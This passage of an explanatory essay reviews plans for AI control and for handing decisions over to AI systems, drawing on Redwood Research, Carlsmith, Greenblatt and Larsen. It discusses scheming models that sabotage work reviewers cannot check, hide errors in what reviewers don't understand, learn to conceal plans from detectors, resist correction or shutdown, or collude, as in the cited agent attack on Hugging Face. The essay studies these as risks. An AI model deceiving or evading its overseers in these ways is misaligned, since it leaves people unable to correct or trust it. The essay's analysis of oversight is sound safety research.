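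Both pauses were meant to fix safeguards. Better safeguards could still help control by widening the window, but Carlsmith wants to use the sweet spot to have models do safety research. The September pause would have stopped much of that research, because running experiments requires tools. With Redwood's hypothetical 30x model, two weeks of safety research would be worth about 14 months at the unaided pace, but two weeks in which nobody can use the model for research would add almost nothing beyond what people do themselves.

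Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer to Carlsmith's idea in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that slowing capabilities progress could allow another year or two for work on alignment, interpretability and testing. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators straight away. They might make a slowdown easier to check, but they would not slow development themselves.

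The AI Futures Project had published more specific options in August. Gan lists them as a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a delay before companies can use their newest models for AI research, and a cap on each company's monthly risk. The choice of option could matter as much as the length of the delay. When Gan adds a foreign rival that keeps racing, his version of the risk cap raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 97 per cent, and his version of the delay on using new models raises it to 87 per cent. Both slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, so the rival catches up when the models are most dangerous. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole takeoff, with 5 per cent of computing power for capabilities and 25 per cent for safety, lowers the chance to 41 per cent.

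These results don't independently confirm Gan's other findings, because all three papers use the same basic equations and the same judgements from the AI Futures Project. The warning about slowing down late is still plausible, and it is another reason to distrust a plan that leaves the whole slowdown to the end.

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties or speed limit. Without a speed limit, more safety work could make the race faster. When the three companies Gan considers must each put 25 per cent of their computing power into safety, they raise the share for capabilities from 50 to 75 per cent, because speed has become less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to about 54 per cent, but the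 companies have less time at each level of capability.

In November, Gan still called the accord the industry's latest response. OpenAI's September pause doesn't seem to have stopped frontier progress for long, because GPT-6.2 Astra is already the latest frontier model. No leading developer has yet announced a pause to do safety research with its existing models.

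## What can developers do when control stops working?

A company whose safeguards are about to fail can stop building stronger models, but only for as long as its lead or an agreement with its rivals allows. If it keeps building them, it has to rely on its models choosing to behave well. Carlsmith calls this situation the "spicy zone", because the AIs could disempower humanity and people are counting on them not to.

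Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is about entering that zone deliberately. Deference, or handoff, means letting AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing outside threats and deciding strategy, without safeguards that would hold if the AIs were scheming. Redwood would much rather have more time first. But if a company is highly rushed and can't get more time, Redwood thinks the company's best option is probably to defer fully to AIs that are only a little more capable than the job requires. It warns that this poses "huge risks", and it doesn't try to prove that the alternatives are worse. Most of the essay covers how to make the handoff go better.

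### From checking everything to checking nothing

A company can choose a middle ground between full control of its AI and full deference to it. Full control means checking the AI's work as if it were the worst kind of schemer, while full deference means trusting it with everything, which would put the company in serious trouble if the AI were working against it. For example, the company might keep weak safeguards that would stop a clumsy schemer but not a skilled one. It might also let AIs choose which alignment experiments to run while people still approve every change to the training of the next model. Redwood Research expects such task-by-task handovers to matter well before anyone defers fully.

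A company could also start deferring to its AI agents without deciding to. Suppose its agents finish 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day. Spending one minute reviewing each would take about 167 hours, so the company would need 21 people working eight-hour days. These reviewers could still approve each task, but they would have little chance of noticing sabotage.

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, distinguishes between handing over trust and handing over decisions. You hand over trust when the AIs could do serious harm if they chose to. A programmer who can't spot a security flaw that Claude might plant in her code has done this, though she may still decide how the program works. You hand over decisions when the AIs determine what happens, even if a person still signs off on it, as when a child king always follows his vizier's advice.

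The AI Futures Project expects the people in charge of powerful AI to trust it too early but wait too long to let it make decisions. AIs might run their own data centres and improve themselves while people still insisted on approving work that the AIs could do faster and better. The world would then face most of the danger of deferring to AIs while missing much of the benefit. But people can have good reasons to delay handing over decisions, even to AIs they trust. A charity's board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or refuse to leave, and still not hire her because she would take the charity in a direction the board didn't want.

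One reader of the draft found the idea of handing over trust unclear. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, but we don't usually say its shareholders have handed over trust to them. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight there is, and whether one AI holds the power or many different AIs check one another. These questions are easier to answer, and a regulator could set rules about them.

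In another comment on the draft of *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Greenblatt said it may well be right to give up control while there is still a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if every alternative is worse. The author urged him not to make this sound normal, but agreed that the alternatives could be worse.

### What would the AIs have to be like?

Greenblatt gives three conditions for a full handover of decisions to go well. The AIs must be wise and competent at tasks that are hard for people to check, such as choosing an AI company's safety strategy. They must really be trying to do these tasks well, and they must not be seeking power for themselves. He suspects the first two conditions may be bigger obstacles in practice than the third.

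A company could compare the AIs with the people they would replace. Handing over a task is safer if the AIs are better than those people at everything the task involves and at least as trustworthy throughout the task. This standard is easier to meet than proving that the AIs are safe, because human researchers also make mistakes and have interests of their own. But copies of one model vary less than people do, and thousands of them may share the same hidden flaw, so a company needs much stronger evidence about an AI than about a new employee.

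Redwood Research also takes top human experts as its target. It thinks AIs with judgement as good as Rohin Shah's, Jared Kaplan's, Daniel Kokotajlo's or Nate Soares's would probably be good enough, even though these four disagree enormously about AI risk. Worse judgement within that range might make the work five times slower without ruining it. But in a close race that delay could itself be fatal, since work that should have taken six days would use up a month of lead.

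The AIs would also have to stay reliable for a long time. Redwood imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of them working at 50 times human speed for months, so each would do a decade or two of work. In that time, they might talk one another into strange beliefs or gradually change their goals, and people might be too far behind to notice.

To test for all this, a company could leave a year of safety research out of a model's training data and see whether the model rediscovers the results. Redwood suggests using research that safety organisations have never published, or giving AIs an early version of a field that people now understand well. It also suggests a trial a fifth as long as the real job. If the AIs are going to work for five months at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial covers about four years of work at human speed. But people might need months or years to judge the trial's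 results, because in some fields checking an argument is nearly as hard as making it.

None of these tests would catch a model that is good at scheming. Redwood mostly assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming separately, and admits that doing so is a large part of the difficulty. Even then, it expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if a company has only a few months for it, and would prefer a few years.

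### Can imperfect AIs build better ones?

The first AIs that developers defer to don't have to be perfect if they are good enough to make each new generation more trustworthy and wiser than the last. Redwood Research calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference", by analogy with a ball that rolls towards the bottom of a basin even if it starts some way up the side.

Suppose each generation of AIs removes half the flaws it inherits. After five generations, about 3 per cent of the original flaws remain. If each generation instead adds 20 per cent to the flaws it inherits, there are about two and a half times as many after five generations as the first AIs had. The first AIs could be equally flawed in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether they can recognise a better successor and want to build it.

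Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but it doesn't know how hard it would be to get AIs into it. People could cover for some weaknesses at first. For example, if the AIs were reliable at everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later generation of AIs was good enough at it. This would work until waiting for human decisions slowed the work too much.

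Redwood also wants the AIs to keep letting some group of people correct them and shut them down, and to leave long-term choices, such as how to govern the world, to humans. If people later became worried, they could in theory take back control, but by then they could do so only if the AIs let them.

### Is one month of lead enough?

The AIs would still be in a race after the handover. They would have to make each successor trustworthy as well as capable, while a reckless rival worked on capability alone. Redwood calls the extra effort to make successors trustworthy a tax and measures it as a share of the effort spent on capabilities.

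Suppose it takes six months at full speed to reach AI that can deal with the rival for good, and both sides have the same fixed stock of chips. If keeping successors trustworthy takes 10 per cent as much effort as making them capable, the careful side takes about 18 days longer. At 50 per cent it takes three months longer, and at ten times the effort it takes five years longer. The company needs at least that much lead when it hands over, so a one-month lead is enough only if the extra effort is below about 17 per cent.

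The AIs may be able to gain more time by negotiating with the rival, persuading governments to act, or giving away alignment methods that are easy enough for the rival to want to use. Redwood Research also expects extra thinking, as opposed to extra chips, to help safety work more than capabilities work, so the tax may fall as AI labour becomes more plentiful.

If the company hands over to AIs that aren't scheming and are good enough at the job, Redwood estimates a more than 90 per cent chance that they manage the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, though it adds a question mark to the figure. If the chance of such a handover is 50 per cent and the alternative always ends in disaster, the plan has about a 45 per cent chance of working.

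Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen are gloomier about the plan as a whole. In their roadmap for a responsible company with a short lead, they call a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" (quoted in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*). This is compatible with the 90 per cent estimate if the hard part is getting to a good start. A longer control window would help most with that part.

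### The argument for an early handover

Some people think the company should hand over to its models while they are still fairly weak. Their argument depends on how much work the company has to do before its lead runs out. Suppose a responsible company is three months ahead of a reckless rival whose AI is about to start improving itself. The company needs to make its own AI much more powerful without losing control of it, which may require breakthroughs in machine learning and in our understanding of how AIs form goals. It also has to negotiate with the rival, deal with governments, and decide whose advice to believe. If people would need 25 to 125 years to do all this, that is 100 to 500 times the length of the lead.

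Much of the research is conceptual work that nobody can score automatically. To check it properly, people would have to read it, learn the new methods and develop a feel for them, which is nearly as hard as doing the work. If people checked the work with help from techniques such as debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides for a human judge, it might go 10 times as fast as human work. Without checking, it might go 500 times as fast, because the AIs could think 50 times faster than people and there could be 100,000 of them in place of a thousand researchers.

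| Work compared with a three-month lead | Human time needed | Time at 10x, with checking | Time at 500x, without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 3 months | 2 days |
| 100 times | 25 years | 2.5 years | 18 days |
| 500 times | 125 years | 12.5 years | 3 months |

If the work is 100 times as long as the lead, careful checking makes the company more than two years late. It can finish on time only by letting the AIs work unchecked. If the work is only 10 times as long, the company can check everything and still finish, so it has little reason to give up control.

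The choice between deferring to AIs and checking their work can reverse when there is less work to do. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AIs working unchecked leave a 10 per cent risk from the rival if they are honest, but always cause a catastrophe if they are scheming. Suppose also that safeguards always hold, but that checking slows the work enough to raise the risk from the rival to 40 per cent. Deferring is then safer if the chance of scheming is below 33 per cent. If there is much less work to do, and checking raises the risk from the rival to only 12 per cent, deferring is safer only if the chance of scheming is below about 2 per cent.

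### Why hand over to weaker models?

According to the early-handover argument, a company should hand work over to a weaker model rather than build the most capable AI possible and watch it closely. If nobody is going to check the work closely enough to stop a schemer, the company must choose a model that is unlikely to be one. A weaker model is probably less likely to scheme. It is also worse at reasoning in secret and at telling tests from real opportunities to misbehave, so the company can put more trust in its evaluations. And it takes less time to build, which leaves more of the company's lead for testing the model and then letting it work.

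Redwood Research would therefore hand over to AIs that think no better than top human experts, though perhaps more than 30 times as fast. It doubts that a smarter model would save much time, since people would still need at least a few months to prepare a safe handover. The AIs can also study for themselves whether to build a smarter successor.

A company that waits too long could get stuck in a cycle. Its current models can't finish the work before its small remaining lead runs out, so it trains a stronger one. Training uses up more of the lead, which leaves the new model even less time, so the company needs a still stronger one. It ends up hurriedly handing the work over to a very capable model that it has barely tested.

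The models can't be too weak, though. If they are noticeably worse than people at conceptual work, they will go off course during a long project, and splitting the project into small tasks for weaker models won't fix this. A company could try to train models directly for conceptual work, so that a model with less general ability would be good enough. Companies have little commercial reason to do this, because customers can't easily tell which AI would give better advice about a ten-year problem. Better reasoning might also help a model plan a deception or notice that its goals differ from its developers'. The hope is that using a less capable model would reduce the risk by more than training it to reason better would increase it.

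Redwood seriously worries that there may be no model both ready for the handover and still roughly human in ability. Some of the work involves fields with very little data, so the AIs might need to learn from a few examples as efficiently as a top expert does. But an AI that could do this, and could also read far more than any person, might soon become vastly superhuman. Redwood guesses that AIs won't need to learn so efficiently, but it isn't confident.

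### How strong is the early-handover argument?

The argument's weakest point is the ratio of 100 to 500, which is a guess not derived from data. The argument fails if the ratio is 10. The speed of 500x is also doubtful. Davidson and Houlden expected a speed-up of only 2 to 32 times from even more AI labour, partly because experiments need chips. Conceptual work may need fewer experiments, but governments and rival companies will still negotiate at human speed. If the unchecked AIs were 30 times as fast as people, 25 years of work would take them ten months. They would miss a three-month deadline too, and the company would have given up control without solving its problem.

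The argument also overlooks ways the risk from the rival could fall without the company's AIs. The rival might run into problems, the two companies might reach an agreement, or a government might intervene. Handing over to schemers gives up all these chances. A catastrophe in the first month is therefore worse than one in the sixth, which favours waiting.

It is also uncertain whether stronger models are more likely to scheme. A lot of misbehaviour seems to come from badly designed training tasks. A more capable model might learn from fewer examples, so people could prepare each one more carefully. If so, waiting for a stronger model might reduce the chance of scheming. But a company whose model is likely to be stolen has an extra reason to stop at a weaker one, because a thief would gain less from it.

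Finally, the argument is meant for a company that is reasonable, in the lead and willing to slow down for safety. A company that is none of these could use it as an excuse to drop its safeguards. An early handover would also do little to stop a chief executive or government that wanted to use the AIs to seize power, and AIs with better strategic judgement could make such a coup easier.

### What control still contributes

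Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap uses two levels of capability to relate control to deference. The first is the lowest level at which AIs could take over the work if they were also aligned. The second is the highest level at which control still works at a reasonable cost. If AIs reach the first level while control still works, the company can pause there with working safeguards and spend most of its lead preparing to hand over the work. If control fails first, the company has to run models it can't contain before any of them is capable enough to take over the work.

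*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* says that, in the second case, Greenblatt and Larsen would probably still continue to the handover level and accept some danger on the way, because the company would then have more time to make the handover safe. If the company has a long lead, they would prefer it to pause earlier.

During the pause, the company would use its models, under supervision, for a huge amount of preparation. The models could build the tests, create training tasks that reward good judgement, look for signs of scheming and study how AIs' goals change during training. Redwood Research also wants control during training, in case a model is temporarily misaligned before it becomes aligned. So a company that expects to defer to its models eventually still needs good safeguards first. How well the handover goes depends partly on how much trustworthy work the company can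 get from models it doesn't yet trust.

The supervised models could investigate whether developers should hand over. They might do the equivalent of several years of research, and people could read samples of their reasoning, raise objections and check whether the models had considered them. This works only if people can judge each part separately, because a scheming model would try to hide its errors in whatever the reviewers didn't understand.

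Some checks could continue after control stops working. Trustworthy AIs of roughly human ability could run safeguards around a stronger model. A company might also set its AIs to watch one another, so that any that wanted to rebel couldn't be sure which others would join. Hated dictators sometimes stay in power for this reason. But it is discouraging that so many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. AIs with different training and goals might find it harder to cooperate than those agents did.

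Redwood doesn't think a scheme based mostly on control can support full deference to AIs, because strategic decisions about how to handle AI are too hard to check reliably. Control can limit what AIs do to computers much more easily than it can protect people from bad advice.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to do worse than the plan they propose. They think companies will probably pass both levels without stopping, keep people nominally involved for too long, and end up deferring to the models because nobody can keep up. Redwood attributes this to a bias in which handing over control sounds more frightening than training a stronger model, even when the stronger model is more dangerous.

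### The case for stopping instead

Some people think that both control and deference rely on AI too early. Carlsmith describes the view that AI labour will remain unsafe or unhelpful for alignment until human researchers have made radical progress. In a stronger version, ordinary people can't make that progress. He understands this to be roughly the view of the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. In early 2024, they wanted humanity to make people more intelligent first, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and then leave alignment to them. Since this would take a long time, the world would probably have to stop developing more capable AI in the meantime.

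The main argument for this view is that training can reward only what people recognise as good. For example, an institute's experts might wrongly believe that advanced AI is decades away, and always give their essay prize to someone who agrees with them. An AI trained on their judgements would not be rewarded for telling them they are wrong. Alignment researchers may be in the same position, because they disagree about which arguments are good and can't easily find out who is right.

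People who favour deference reply that a company could train AIs to change their minds the way good researchers do, instead of training them to hold those researchers' current beliefs. The company could test this on questions whose answers people know but the AI doesn't. An AI that reasons well about those questions might, after the equivalent of decades of work, reach the conclusions that good researchers would have reached in the same time. This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on the AI also reasoning well about questions whose answers nobody knows, which people can't check.

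Scheming makes the problem worse. If a company catches its model planning a betrayal and trains it until the warnings stop, it may only have taught the model to hide its plans. The company could keep a second detector out of the training and check whether it still finds signs of scheming. But each time the company changes its methods in response to the second detector's results, that detector becomes less independent too. Redwood's early-handover plan depends on solving this problem quickly, and nobody has shown how to do that.

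Carlsmith takes these worries seriously. He quotes Leahy and colleagues, who complain that plans to align AI with the help of AI never "pay the cost of alignment", because at some point they assume, without saying so, that somebody has solved the problem. But he thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour before anyone has made an extremely serious effort to use it safely. In his essay on automating alignment research, he thinks we have "a real shot" at using it safely, though he also finds failure plausible. He expects a long global pause to be very hard to achieve, so he wants strong evidence before relying on a pause alone.

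The 2026 experiments on automated research give some support to each side. Models succeeded on scored tasks, which suggests that supervised AI can already help with parts of alignment. But they handled open-ended questions badly, and deference requires AIs that are excellent at those. *AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario with much more lead time than the roadmap assumes. In a discussion of it, one of its authors said that people should mostly be handing over to AIs by the end of the scenario, but conceded that making AIs good enough at philosophy "may be very difficult and not happen by default".

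A halt meant to last until enhanced people can take over the research may have to hold for years. Greenblatt and Larsen guess, with great uncertainty, that copying human minds into computers would take three to five years with help from fairly powerful AIs and perhaps trillions of dollars. It would presumably take longer if the world stopped before building such AIs. In Gan's example, a pause between two countries broke down after 19 months, so an agreement would have to be far more durable than that.

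If the world could stop for that long, Redwood and MIRI's leaders would both want it to slow AI development. They differ more over what to do if it won't. Redwood would make a rushed handover to AIs once its best guess was that this was less dangerous than the alternatives. MIRI's leaders would expect such a handover to fail, so they would keep pressing for an agreement to slow down.

A single company could also stop and let its rivals overtake it, which Greenblatt and Larsen call "self immolation". The company would put all its resources into safety research, offer the results to the leading developer, and show governments that it meant its warnings about the danger. They doubt that a chief executive would agree to this, and rivals might ignore the research. But Greenblatt and Larsen warn companies to be careful with the second objection, because it is convenient for anyone who wants to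 stay in the lead.
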